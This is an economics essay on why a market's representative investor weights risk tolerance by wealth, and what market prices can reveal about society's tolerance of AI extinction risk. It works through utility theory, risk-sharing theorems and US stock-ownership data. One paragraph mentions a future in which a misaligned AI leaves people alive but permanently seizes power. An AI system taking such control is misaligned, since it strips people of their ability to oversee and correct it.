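# Wealth-weighted representative agents and what markets reveal about tolerance of AI catastrophe risk

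## What would it mean for markets to reveal a tolerance of catastrophe?

Economists often describe a whole market as if one investor, called the representative agent, had set its prices. They then infer from the prices what attitude to risk that investor must have. They mostly use this method to study stocks and bonds, but it also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think advanced AI could bring very fast economic growth but could also cause human extinction. Investors still finance its development, which might seem to show that society has considered the gamble and accepted it.

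Because wealth is unequal, the representative agent's attitude to risk is an average that gives the rich more weight. The tolerance of catastrophe that an economist infers from markets may therefore differ from an average that counts everyone equally.

The inference has three steps: prices and investment reveal the preferences of a representative agent, that agent stands for society, and society therefore accepts the risk. Economists have attempted something close to the first step. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, studied how market prices could help forecast the arrival of transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major AI models. Both studies concern what investors expect.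 Inferring what society accepts from those expectations requires a theory of preferences and a view about whose preferences count.

### A gamble on half of one's consumption

The usual theory of preferences under risk is expected utility. A person assigns a number, called utility, to each level of consumption (the goods and services used in a year). To judge a risky prospect, the person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The person prefers the prospect with the highest total.

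Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. An extra 1,000 dollars matters more to someone living on 10,000 a year than to someone living on 100,000. This makes people averse to risk, because a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds.

How fast marginal utility falls is the thing to measure. The most common formula is

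$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

with $u(c)=\log c$ when $\gamma=1$. Marginal utility is then $c^{-\gamma}$. The number $\gamma$ (gamma) is relative risk aversion, and it expresses how strongly a person dislikes proportional swings in consumption. Its inverse, $1/\gamma$, is relative risk tolerance. Under this formula a rich person and a poor person with the same $\gamma$ would give up the same share of their consumption to escape a gamble on half of it.

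In that gamble, a fair coin decides whether a person's consumption rises or falls by half, so consumption of 1 becomes either 1.5 or 0.5, with an average of 1. The person would find a sure amount $x$ just as good as the gamble if $u(x)=\tfrac12u(1.5)+\tfrac12u(0.5)$.

| $\gamma$ | Sure consumption as good as the gamble | Sacrifice to avoid the gamble | Value of an extra unit after losing, relative to winning |
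|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 13% | 3 times |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% | 9 times |
| 8 | 0.55 | 45% | 6,561 times |

With $\gamma$ of 8, the person would give up 45% of consumption for certain to avoid an even chance of losing 50%, which is nearly as much as they would give up if the 50% loss were certain.

Mankiw and Zeldes (1991), in *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders*, used a similar gamble to check estimates from financial data. Their coin flip paid either 50,000 or 100,000 dollars of consumption. A person with a $\gamma$ of 1 would swap it for a sure 70,711 dollars, while a person with a $\gamma$ of 20 would settle for 51,858, which they found implausible. Yet on annual data from 1890 to 1979, the standard model needed a $\gamma$ of about 26 to explain why US stocks had beaten short-term government debt by about six percentage points a year. The $\gamma$ an economist infers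 from prices therefore depends partly on the model, and it can be far from anything people would recognise in their own choices.

Differences in $\gamma$ also matter more when the stakes are larger. *Risk Aversion* (2004), a web post that reproduces a table by the economist Christian Gollier, gives the share of wealth that people would pay to escape a risk. When the risk concerns 10% of wealth, someone with a $\gamma$ of 1 would pay 0.5% and someone with a $\gamma$ of 10 would pay 4.4%. At 30% of wealth, they would pay 4.6% and 24.4%, so the gap grows from about four percentage points to about twenty. An error about $\gamma$ that is hardly noticeable in everyday choices can therefore dominate the answer when the stakes are catastrophic.

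In this simple formula, $\gamma$ also governs how willing a person is to move consumption between years. Richer formulas separate this willingness from risk aversion, but they are harder to follow. With the simple formula, an estimate of $\gamma$ based on saving or interest rates may reflect attitudes to the timing of consumption as much as attitudes to risk.

### From one person to a market

Marginal utility also explains why assets have the prices they do. A claim that pays out in hard times is worth more than one that pays the same amount in good times, because people value each unit more when they have little. The stochastic discount factor puts a number on this. For each possible future state of the world, it is the value today of one unit of consumption in that state, divided by the state's probability. Writing it as $M$, and an asset's payoff as $Y$, the price today is the probability-weighted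 average of the product:

$$\text{price}=E[M\,Y].$$

For a single person with the utility function above, $M=\beta\,(c_{\text{future}}/c_{\text{now}})^{-\gamma}$, where $\beta$ is a number, usually a little below 1, for the person's patience.

Each person has a private value of $M$ for each state, and these values can differ. Suppose one person values consumption in a recession more than another does. Both gain if the first buys recession insurance from the second, and they keep trading until their values agree. In complete markets people can trade every risk, so everyone ends up with the same $M$. An economist can then construct a representative agent, an imagined single investor who consumes everything the economy consumes and whose $M$ is consistent with observed prices. Andrews and Farboodi build theirs by taking a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the resulting agent need not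 resemble anyone in particular.

Real markets are incomplete, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the assumption of complete markets implausible. For example, ordinary investors cannot buy founders' stakes in private AI companies, or shares in companies that do not exist yet. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) builds a model around this limit, in which people buy listed AI stocks as partial insurance against losing their income to AI. (Chen supplied the outline and the tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.) In such a market, the prices of listed stocks depend on the people who trade them, whose consumption can move quite differently from everyone else's.

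A social welfare function ranks outcomes for a whole group, given how well each member fares. Adopting one means making an ethical judgement about whose gains and losses matter, and how much. A representative agent can have the same mathematical form, but it is a device for reproducing prices. The second step of the inference, from the agent to society, treats that device as if it were an ethical judgement.

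### Three meanings of "risk tolerance"

Even for a single investor, "tolerates the risk" is ambiguous. It may mean that the investor does not much mind swings in consumption (a low $\gamma$). It may mean that the investor thinks catastrophe is unlikely, which is a belief, not a tolerance. Or it may mean that the investor would knowingly accept some chance of death in return for a gain.

The first two cannot be separated using a price alone. Suppose a contract sells for 0.04 units of consumption today and pays one unit next year if everyone's consumption has halved. Ignoring impatience, its price is the probability of the disaster times $2^{\gamma}$, the factor by which halving consumption raises marginal utility. An investor with $\gamma$ of 2 who puts the probability at 1% would pay 0.04 units. So would an investor with $\gamma$ of 1 who puts it at 2%, and one with $\gamma$ of 8 who puts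 it at 1 in 6,400.

Accepting a chance of death is a separate matter, because it depends on something that the coin gamble never touches. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a model of the choice between AI-driven growth and extinction, gives death a utility of zero and adds a constant $\bar u$ to the utility of being alive:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The constant cancels out of any choice between two levels of consumption, since the person is alive either way. It also drops out of $M$, which contains only marginal utilities. But it determines how much a person loses by dying. Economists usually express the constant through the value-of-life ratio $v$, which is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts $v$ at about 6 for the average American, based on a year of life worth about 250,000 dollars and annual consumption of about 40,000.

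Someone with $\gamma$ of 2 is offered a permanent doubling of consumption in exchange for a one-off chance of immediate death. If $v$ is 6, utility is 6 before the doubling and 6.5 after it, so the person accepts any chance of death up to $1-6/6.5$, or 7.7%, which we call the accepted-risk threshold. If $v$ is 3, the two utilities are 3 and 3.5 and the threshold is 14.3%. These two people would answer the coin gamble identically and, with the same beliefs, would pay the same for the disaster contract, but the second would accept nearly twice the risk of death. Data on ordinary asset prices could not tell them apart in this model, so Jones has to take $v$ from estimates of the value that people place on a life.

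### Extinction and disasters that leave survivors

"Catastrophe" also covers two kinds of event that can push prices in opposite directions. A terrible recession, or a wave of automation that destroys most people's wages, leaves survivors who still own things and trade, while extinction leaves nobody to collect a payoff.

In an economy with no growth and no impatience, a safe bond that pays one unit next year would normally cost 1. If there is a 1% chance that consumption halves, and $\gamma$ is 2, a unit in the bad state is worth four times as much as usual, and the bond's price rises to $0.99+0.01\times4=1.03$. If there is a 1% chance of extinction instead, the price falls to 0.99. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, people presumably place no value on payouts after humanity has gone, so $M$ is zero in that state. A future of unlimited plenty would also drive $M$ to zero, since nobody would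 need the extra unit, so in their model one could not tell from bond prices which of these two futures investors expected.

Chen's model distinguishes survivable upheavals from extinction. In a survivable upheaval, total consumption jumps by 50% but the typical household's consumption falls by 25%, while AI companies take a larger share of the economy. Their stocks pay out just when the household needs the money, so it bids up their price in advance. This motive weakens as extinction makes up more of the risk, because nobody would survive to use the payout. A high price for AI stocks could therefore reflect fear of a survivable upheaval among people who have no tolerance for extinction.

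The formula breaks down if extinction is treated as the limiting case of a disaster, with consumption at zero. When $\gamma$ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a person who took the formula literally would refuse even the smallest chance of extinction, whatever the reward. Chen remarks that consumption after extinction is better left undefined, and Jones avoids the problem by assigning a separate utility to death.

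A third case falls between these two and is harder to classify. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that "existential risk" includes not only extinction but also futures in which a misaligned AI leaves people alive but permanently takes power from them. Whether today's asset prices would reflect such a future depends on whether the survivors could still collect on what they own. If they could not, the future would have the same effect as extinction on the value of a bond, though it would certainly be different for the people living through it.

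### Counting everyone equally

To ask whether markets overstate society's tolerance, one needs something to compare them with. The benchmark here is the equal-weight social welfare function, the sum of everyone's expected utility with the same weight on each person:

$$W=\sum_i E[u_i].$$

Its accepted-risk threshold is the highest probability of extinction at which $W$ would still be higher with AI than without it.

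Adding utilities assumes that they are comparable between people, which behaviour alone cannot establish. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a thousand leaves that person's choices unchanged but makes them dominate the sum. "Equal weight" therefore has no meaning without a common scale. If everyone has the same utility function, the obvious choice is to use it for everybody, but if their values of $\gamma$ differ, no scale is obvious and the choice can affect the answer.

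Harsanyi notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that everyone makes these comparisons in daily life, but that many economists and philosophers argue people know too little about other minds for the comparisons to be meaningful. A utilitarian needs them to determine whether one person's gain in utility exceeds another's loss. Harsanyi's earlier paper, *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), treats social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities. On that account, whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much is known about the individuals.

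Another objection to the benchmark is that, as Jones observes, a sum of this kind treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as no better or worse than a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and a welfare function that reflected this feeling would accept less risk. Equal weighting corrects for unequal wealth but does not settle whether extinction is worse.

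A toy economy of 100 people illustrates the comparison. Ten of them own 55% of the wealth and account for 55% of consumption, and the other ninety have the remaining 45% of each. If average consumption is 1, each of the ten consumes 5.5 and each of the ninety consumes 0.5. Everyone within a group is alike. The two groups may have the same $\gamma$ or different ones, and the gains from AI may go to either group.

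Giving each group the same share of consumption as of wealth is a simplification. Andrews and Farboodi cite evidence that wealthy households consume a smaller fraction of their wealth, so the consumption gap would probably be narrower in a real economy with this division of wealth.

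## Why does the representative investor weight people by wealth?

Suppose that in the hundred-person economy each of the ten rich people has a $\gamma$ of 2 and each of the other ninety has a $\gamma$ of 8. An economist who observed only prices and total consumption would infer a $\gamma$ of 3.02 for the whole economy, which is much closer to the rich people's 2 than to the others' 8. This figure follows from how much money each person is willing to put at risk, not from any ethical judgement.

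The values 2 and 8 are invented, but real people differ at least this much. *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules* (Hara, Huang and Kuzmics, 2007) cites survey evidence that the median $\gamma$ is around 7, with 5% of people at 1.3 or lower and another 5% at 33 or higher.

### From individual portfolios to a market average

Imagine that people can hold two things: a fund that owns the whole stock market, and a safe asset. Let $e$ be the fund's expected excess return, meaning how much more it earns on average than the safe asset, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of its return. Someone who puts a share $s$ of their wealth into the fund gains $se$ on average and bears a variance of $s^2\sigma^2$. For a person with constant $\gamma$, the value of this position is approximately

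$$s\,e-\tfrac12\,\gamma\,s^2\sigma^2.$$

The gain rises in proportion to $s$, but the cost of the risk rises with its square, so beyond some point more stock is not worth having. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

$$s=\frac{e}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}.$$

A person with a $\gamma$ of 2 therefore invests four times the share that a person with a $\gamma$ of 8 does. Wealth does not enter the rule, so a rich person and a poor person with the same $\gamma$ choose the same share. Friedman and Roley (1979) showed in *A Note on the Derivation of Linear Homogeneous Asset Demand Functions* that, when people can adjust their portfolios continuously, constant $\gamma$ and normally distributed returns are enough to make asset demands proportional to wealth and linear in expected returns.

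Wealth enters when one adds up the money. A person with wealth $w_i$ invests $w_i\,e/(\gamma_i\sigma^2)$. If people together want more stock than exists, they bid up its price, which lowers $e$ until total demand equals supply. A representative agent who owned all the wealth, $W=\sum_i w_i$, would have to want the same total at the same $e$:

$$\frac{W\,e}{\gamma_{\text{market}}\,\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{w_i\,e}{\gamma_i\,\sigma^2}
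\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{market}}}=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{W}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma_i}.$$

The representative agent's relative risk tolerance is thus the wealth-weighted average of individual tolerances. In the hundred-person economy it is $0.55/2+0.45/8=0.331$, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of $1/0.331=3.02$.

Suppose that all wealth is ultimately invested in the stock market, so that one person can hold the safe asset only by lending to another. If the standard deviation of returns is 15%, the excess return has to be 6.8% for the market to clear. At that return, the ten want to invest 151% of their wealth in stocks and the ninety only 38% of theirs. The ninety therefore lend the ten 28% of the economy's wealth, and the ten end up owning 83% of the stock market. Longstaff and Wang, in *Asset Pricing and the Credit Market*, describe the credit market's central role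 as letting less risk-averse people borrow to hold risky assets and so carry more of the risk.

A rich person's attitude to risk counts for more because more money moves when it changes. The market's $\gamma$ would rise from 3.02 to 3.22 if one of the ten became as cautious as the ninety, but would fall only to 3.00 if one of the ninety became as bold as the ten. Total risk tolerance changes eleven times as much in the first case, which is exactly the ratio of the two people's wealth.

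Averaging tolerance also limits how much cautious people can affect the result, because tolerance cannot go below zero. Someone with an enormous $\gamma$ stays out of the stock market. Even if all ninety refused to bear any risk, the market's $\gamma$ would be only $2/0.55$, or 3.64, and it could not go higher as long as the ten kept their wealth and their risk tolerance.

### Two reasons the figure is low

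Averaging people's tolerances and converting the result back into a $\gamma$ gives the harmonic mean of their $\gamma$ values, which is lower than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean unless everyone has the same $\gamma$. The market figure is therefore low both because it is a harmonic mean and because it weights people by wealth.

| | Arithmetic mean of $\gamma$ | Harmonic mean of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
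| Each person counts once | 7.4 | 6.15 |
| Each person counts in proportion to wealth | 4.7 | 3.02 |

The harmonic mean by headcount, 6.15, is the $\gamma$ that the market would reveal if the same hundred people kept their attitudes but had equal wealth. The gap between 3.02 and 6.15 is therefore due only to weighting by wealth, while the gap between 3.02 and 7.4 also includes the effect of using a harmonic mean.

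Unequal wealth alone does not produce a gap. If all hundred people had a $\gamma$ of 8, the market's $\gamma$ would be 8 however unequal they were. Writing $\bar w$ for average wealth, the difference between the two averages of tolerance is a covariance across people:

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{W}\cdot\frac1{\gamma_i}-\frac1n\sum_i\frac1{\gamma_i}=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w},\frac1{\gamma_i}\right).$$

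Weighting by wealth makes the market look more tolerant than the headcount only if richer people are more tolerant, which is an empirical question. If the values were swapped, so that the ten had a $\gamma$ of 8 and the ninety a $\gamma$ of 2, the market figure would be 3.40 and the harmonic mean by headcount would be 2.16. The market would then make people look more cautious than they typically are.

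### Sharing risk without choosing a portfolio

The portfolio argument depends on a particular pair of assets and an approximate rule for choosing between them. In the 1960s, Karl Borch and Robert Wilson developed a more general result that needs neither. Hara and colleagues restate it for an economy with one good and one period, where people agree on probabilities but have different utility functions.

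Choose a positive weight $\lambda_i$ for each person. Then, for each possible level of total consumption $x$, divide $x$ among the people so as to solve

$$\max_{c_1,\dots,c_n}\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,u_i(c_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i c_i=x.$$

An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Every efficient allocation solves this problem for some set of weights. Each person's consumption then depends only on total consumption. If one farm's crop fails but another farm's bumper crop makes up the loss, nobody eats more or less, because people have already insured each other against everything except changes in the total.

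*Aggregation, risk sharing, and pareto optimality*, a set of teaching notes, works through a case in which two people have equal weights but one is twice as risk-averse as the other. If their $\gamma$s are 2 and 1, the bolder person's consumption is the square of the cautious person's. When total consumption is 2, each gets 1. When it is 6, the cautious person gets 2 and the bolder one gets 4. When it is 0.75, the cautious person gets 0.5 and the bolder one gets 0.25. The cautious person accepts a smaller share when total consumption is high in exchange for a larger share when it is low.

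How risk-averse is the group as a whole? Let $u(x)$ be the highest weighted sum that the group can reach with total $x$. This function serves as the representative agent's utility. At the best division, moving a little consumption from one person to another cannot raise the sum, so everyone's weighted marginal utility must be the same, and it must equal the value of an extra unit to the group:

$$\lambda_i\,u_i'(c_i)=u'(x)\quad\text{for everyone}.$$

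This has to hold at every total, so one can differentiate both sides with respect to $x$ and divide the result by the original equation:

$$\frac{u_i''(c_i)}{u_i'(c_i)}\cdot\frac{dc_i}{dx}=\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)}.$$

Now define a person's absolute risk tolerance as $t_i=-u_i'(c_i)/u_i''(c_i)$, and the representative agent's as $t=-u'(x)/u''(x)$. Unlike relative risk tolerance, this concerns swings measured in units of consumption, not percentages. The equation becomes

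$$\frac{dc_i}{dx}=\frac{t_i}{t}.$$

When the total changes by one unit, each person takes a part of the change in proportion to their absolute risk tolerance. Those parts must add up to one unit, so

$$t=\sum_i t_i.$$

This is the theorem: absolute risk tolerances add up. It holds for any smooth, risk-averse utility functions and any set of weights.

For the utility function with constant $\gamma$, absolute risk tolerance is $c_i/\gamma_i$, and the representative agent's is $x/\gamma_{\text{market}}$. Substituting these and dividing by $x$ gives

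$$\frac1{\gamma_{\text{market}}}=\sum_i\frac{c_i}{x}\cdot\frac1{\gamma_i}.$$

The weights are now shares of consumption, whereas in the portfolio argument they were shares of wealth. The hundred-person economy is constructed so that the two are equal. When they differ, consumption shares are the correct weights for this theorem.

Each of the ten has an absolute risk tolerance of $5.5/2=2.75$, and each of the ninety has $0.5/8=0.0625$, so one rich person can absorb as much of a shock as 44 of the others. Together, the ten have 27.5 and the ninety have 5.6, so the ten take 83% of any small change in total consumption. That matches their share of the stock market in the portfolio calculation.

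Tran and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Behavior of Savings and Asset Prices*, express the same result using these shares of the next shock. The "market-revealed" $\gamma$ is the arithmetic mean of individual $\gamma$s, weighted by how much of the next shock each person will bear. Here that is $0.83\times2+0.17\times8=3.02$, as before. On this reading, the $\gamma$ that an economist infers from prices describes the people who have agreed to carry the risk. The ninety have paid to avoid most of it, so their dislike of it gets little weight in the average.

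### Weights on tolerance and weights on utility

The theorem holds for any set of $\lambda$s. Negishi (1960) derived the market's own $\lambda$s in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, while trying to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply matches demand and everyone has made the best choice they can afford.

Negishi's proof starts with arbitrary weights on people's utilities, finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum, and works out the prices that support it. At those prices, some people may consume more than they can afford and others less. Lowering the weights of the overspenders and raising those of the underspenders brings the allocation closer to one that people could buy with their own incomes. Negishi used a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of weights needs no adjustment. With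 those weights, everyone spends exactly their income, and the allocation is a market equilibrium.

Those are the market weights, now also called Negishi weights. Their size follows from comparing two conditions. A person shopping at price $p$ buys until $u_i'(c_i)=\mu_i\,p$, where $\mu_i$ is their marginal utility of wealth, the extra utility they would get from a little more money. The weighted sum is at its highest when $\lambda_i\,u_i'(c_i)=p$. Both can hold only if

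$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{\mu_i}.$$

If the price of consumption is 1, this is simply $1/u_i'(c_i)$, which for people with a common $\gamma$ is $c_i^{\gamma}$.

These weights differ from the weights in the average of risk tolerances. A weight on tolerance is proportional to consumption, while a weight on utility is proportional to consumption raised to the power $\gamma$. In the hundred-person economy with a common $\gamma$, the two sets of weights compare as follows.

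| Common $\gamma$ | Weight of one of the ten on tolerance, relative to one of the ninety | Weight of one of the ten on utility, relative to one of the ninety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 121 |
| 8 | 11 | about 214 million |

The market weights offset differences in how much utility people gain from extra consumption. With a $\gamma$ of 2, an extra unit of consumption adds 0.033 to the utility of one of the ten and 4 to the utility of one of the ninety. Multiplying these gains by the market weights, 30.25 and 0.25, makes both equal to 1. An extra unit then counts the same whoever receives it, so redistribution cannot raise the weighted sum, and the existing allocation comes out as the best one. Weights calculated this way would give the same result for any starting distribution of wealth. Whether a government should use such weights is an ethical question that Negishi's proof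 does not address.

Unlike the weights on tolerance, the weights on utility depend on how one measures utility. If an economist multiplies one person's utility function by a thousand, that person's market weight falls to a thousandth of what it was, and nothing else changes. Zimper (2022), in *Belief aggregation for representative agent models*, compares this rescaling to a personal currency. Everyone faces the same prices and converts them into private units, which leaves relative prices unchanged. The market's $\gamma$ of 3.02 is therefore the same on any scale.

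An equal-weight social welfare function has no such protection, because it fixes the weights at 1 and so gives full effect to the scale. This is why neither headcount mean, 6.15 or 7.4, is the risk aversion of an equal-weight welfare function. Suppose that everyone's consumption rises or falls by the same percentage. The welfare function's own relative risk aversion is then

$$\gamma_W=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i\,c_i^{1-\gamma_i}}{\sum_i c_i^{1-\gamma_i}}.$$

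In the hundred-person economy this comes to 8.00, because in these units the utilities of the poor, cautious ninety far outweigh those of the other ten. If we measure the same consumption in units a tenth of the size, so that the average is 10, it comes to 2.04. The people and their choices are the same in both calculations, and only the scale for comparing their utilities has changed. If everyone has the same $\gamma$, $\gamma_W$ equals that value in any unit.

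### Why the average shifts in booms and slumps

Risk-tolerant people hold more stock, so their share of total wealth, and therefore their weight in the average, rises and falls with the market. Dumas (1989), in *Two-Person Dynamic Equilibrium in the Capital Market*, modelled two investors with different risk aversion and showed that the division of wealth between them fluctuates randomly and becomes one of the variables that describe the state of the market. Each investor therefore has a reason to hedge against changes in that division.

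In the hundred-person economy, the condition that weighted marginal utilities stay equal determines the exact effect. If the consumption of each of the ninety changes by a factor of $y$, the consumption of each of the ten changes by a factor of $y^4$, because the ninety's $\gamma$ is four times as large. Solving for the $y$ that gives the right total consumption produces the following results.

| Total consumption | Each of the ten | Each of the ninety | Share of the ten | Representative agent's $\gamma$ |
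|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.66 | 0.37 | 33% | 4.00 |
| 100 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 55% | 3.02 |
| 200 | 14.29 | 0.63 | 71% | 2.55 |

Nobody in this table has changed their attitude to risk. When total consumption halves, the ten lose 70% of theirs and the ninety lose 26%, so the cautious ninety make up more of what remains. When it doubles, most of the gain goes to the ten. Longstaff and Wang liken such a position to holding call options on the economy, bought in effect from more cautious people. (A call option is a right to buy at a fixed price, which pays off when values rise.)

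According to the teaching notes, the market weights on utility stay fixed in complete markets. They depend on what people owned before anyone knew how things would turn out. People's shares of consumption do change, and the weights on tolerance change with them.

Hara and colleagues prove in general that if each person's relative risk aversion is constant but people differ, the representative agent's relative risk aversion falls as total consumption rises. So no single constant $\gamma$ describes the representative agent, even though one describes each person in the economy.

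This matters for large losses. Suppose an economist estimates a $\gamma$ of 3.02 from ordinary fluctuations and uses it to value a unit of consumption in a disaster that halves total consumption. The economist would value the unit at $2^{3.02}$, or 8.1, times its normal value. In the table's economy the correct multiple is 10.9, because risk aversion rises as total consumption falls. If the disaster has a 1% probability, a contract that pays one unit when it happens would cost 0.109, but the economist would predict 0.081.

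In *Catching Up with the Joneses*, Chan and Kogan (2000) examined whether such shifts could explain stock market behavior. Their model contains a continuum of investors who differ in risk aversion. Those less averse than average borrow to put more than 100% of their wealth into stocks, so the representative agent's risk aversion falls after good returns and rises after bad ones. As a result, expected returns and volatility are high when stock prices are low, as in the data. Otherwise similar models in which everyone has the same risk aversion predict the opposite link between volatility and stock prices.

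The boldest investors' portfolios grow faster on average, so a model of this kind has to explain why these investors do not end up owning everything. Chan and Kogan find that with ordinary preferences, they eventually would. Chan and Kogan avoid this by assuming that people care about their consumption relative to the economy's recent standard of living. The bold then spend a larger fraction of their wealth in good times, which keeps the distribution of wealth stable. Gârleanu and Panageas (2007), in *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold*, get the same stability from births and deaths. In their model, even the most successful investors eventually die, and new people of every type enter with the same earnings and no financial wealth.

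The shift seems too small to account for everything economists see. Xiouros and Zapatero (2010), in *The Representative Agent of an Economy with External Habit Formation*, studied a large class of economies like Chan and Kogan's and found that differences in risk aversion alone cannot explain how much the Sharpe ratio varies. This ratio, an asset's expected excess return divided by its standard deviation, measures how much the market pays for bearing risk. Other forces probably also move the $\gamma$ that economists infer, so a rise in $\gamma$ during a slump is weak evidence that wealth has passed to more cautious people.

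### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on expected utility, complete markets and common beliefs, and economists know something about what happens when each assumption fails.

Under expected utility, the representative agent's $\gamma$ always lies between those of the most and least cautious people. Gârleanu and Panageas also consider recursive preferences, which separate risk aversion from the willingness to move consumption between years. With these preferences, the market's reward for risk can be higher than if everyone were the more cautious type. This happens because trade between the types makes each person's consumption follow persistent trends, even when total consumption grows unpredictably, and people with recursive preferences care about such trends when they value assets. An economist who read the resulting prices as an average of attitudes would infer more caution than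 anyone in the economy has.

Even under expected utility, some of the representative agent's traits fall outside the range of individuals' traits. Tran and Zeckhauser show this for prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person save. In an economy with two types of people, whose $\gamma$s are 0.1 and 10, the types' prudence is 1.1 and 11, but the representative agent's can reach about 30. Each person is uncertain about their own place in the economy as well as its total output. Heavy saving lowers interest rates, so a low interest rate doesn't necessarily mean that any individual is very cautious.

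Complete markets are what guarantee that the market allocation is efficient and therefore solves the weighted problem. Without them, a weaker form of the result survives. The teaching notes derive it for a world where consumption moves in small, continuous steps. A person who freely trades an asset adjusts their holding until the excess return equals their $\gamma$ times the covariance between the asset's return $R$ and their own consumption growth:

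$$e=\gamma_i\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(R,\frac{dc_i}{c_i}\right).$$

Multiplying both sides by $c_i/\gamma_i$ and adding up over everyone gives

$$e\sum_i\frac{c_i}{\gamma_i}=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(R,\,dx\right),$$

and dividing by total consumption $x$ brings back the same consumption-weighted average of $1/\gamma_i$. The argument requires no insurance against job loss or illness, because the risks that people cannot share average out of the sum.

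The version of the theorem that tolerates missing markets still requires everyone in the sum to trade the asset. Someone who owns no stock does not satisfy the first equation, and leaving such people out changes both the average and the consumption it refers to. The theorem also requires changes in consumption to be small. When consumption jumps, the change in marginal utility is no longer roughly proportional to the change in consumption, so one cannot add up individual covariances in this way. This version is therefore reliable for everyday swings but not for a catastrophe, which is a very large jump. Whether risks that nobody can trade raise or lower the risk that a society would accept is a separate question.

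### Beliefs are averaged too

Hara and colleagues say common beliefs are crucial to treating the weighted sum as one agent's expected utility. When people disagree about probabilities, an economist can still construct a representative agent in complete markets, but must give that agent beliefs as well as a $\gamma$.

In the simplest case, everyone has a $\gamma$ of 1. The representative agent's probability for each state is then the wealth-weighted average of individual probabilities, a result that Zimper derives and that goes back to Mark Rubinstein in 1976. The reason is similar to the portfolio argument. A person with a $\gamma$ of 1 spends a fraction of their wealth on each state equal to the probability they assign to it, so total spending on a state is the sum of each person's probability multiplied by their wealth.

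Suppose everyone in the hundred-person economy now has a $\gamma$ of 1. The ten think there is a 1% chance of a disaster that halves consumption, and the ninety think the chance is 5%. The representative agent's probability is $0.55\times1\%+0.45\times5\%$, or 2.8%, while the average by headcount is 4.6%. Ignoring impatience, a contract that pays one unit in the disaster would cost 0.056, or 0.092 if wealth were equal and beliefs unchanged.

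For other values of a common $\gamma$, Zimper's formula for the representative agent's probability $\pi(s)$ of state $s$ is

$$\pi(s)\;\propto\;\Big(\sum_i\big(\lambda_i\,\pi_i(s)\big)^{1/\gamma}\Big)^{\gamma},$$

scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The market weights $\lambda_i$ appear in it directly, so richer people's beliefs still count for more.

A price alone cannot separate an investor's beliefs from their attitude to risk, and the same problem arises with differences between investors. Tran and Zeckhauser prove that people who disagree about growth share risk exactly as they would in another economy where they differed only in risk aversion and output followed a different path. Panageas's (2020) survey, *The Implications of Heterogeneity and Inequality for Asset Pricing*, likewise concludes that models in which investors differ in preferences, beliefs or access to markets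 have similar implications for the reward for risk.

Zimper notes that when wealth is unequal, the representative agent's beliefs will generally contain an error even if individual errors cancel out across people. If the true chance of disaster in the example were 4.6%, the hundred people would be exactly right on average, but market prices would imply a 2.8% chance.

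## Who owns the assets, and are they less averse to risk?

Weighting by wealth makes a market look more tolerant of risk than the people in it only if wealth is unequal and richer people are more tolerant of risk. Stock wealth is clearly unequal. It is harder to establish that richer people are more tolerant of risk, because they could hold riskier portfolios for other reasons.

### Who holds the stock

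In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of US households held 50.9% of household-owned corporate stock and mutual fund shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, while the poorest half held 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The average household in the top 1% therefore owned about 4,200 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. For the same quarter, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the richest 10% held 88% and the next 40% held 11%.

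These percentages leave out pensions and retirement accounts, through which many middle-income people own stock. Liverance puts the top 10%'s share at about 82% when retirement accounts are included. The percentages also include shares in privately held corporations, which the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count as "corporate equities".

The figure for the bottom half is uncertain. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series gave 1.1% for the first quarter, almost twice the figure it later gave for the second quarter. Poorer households are very unlikely to have sold nearly half their stock in three months. Revised data are a likelier explanation, because the accounts combine quarterly national totals with a household survey that takes place every three years.

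The Federal Reserve published the latest round of that survey in October 2026 as *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of families owned some stock in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% directly owned shares in individual companies. Among those families, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, because a few portfolios are very large. The 44% of families without stock owned none directly or indirectly, so stock prices carry very little information about their attitude to risk.

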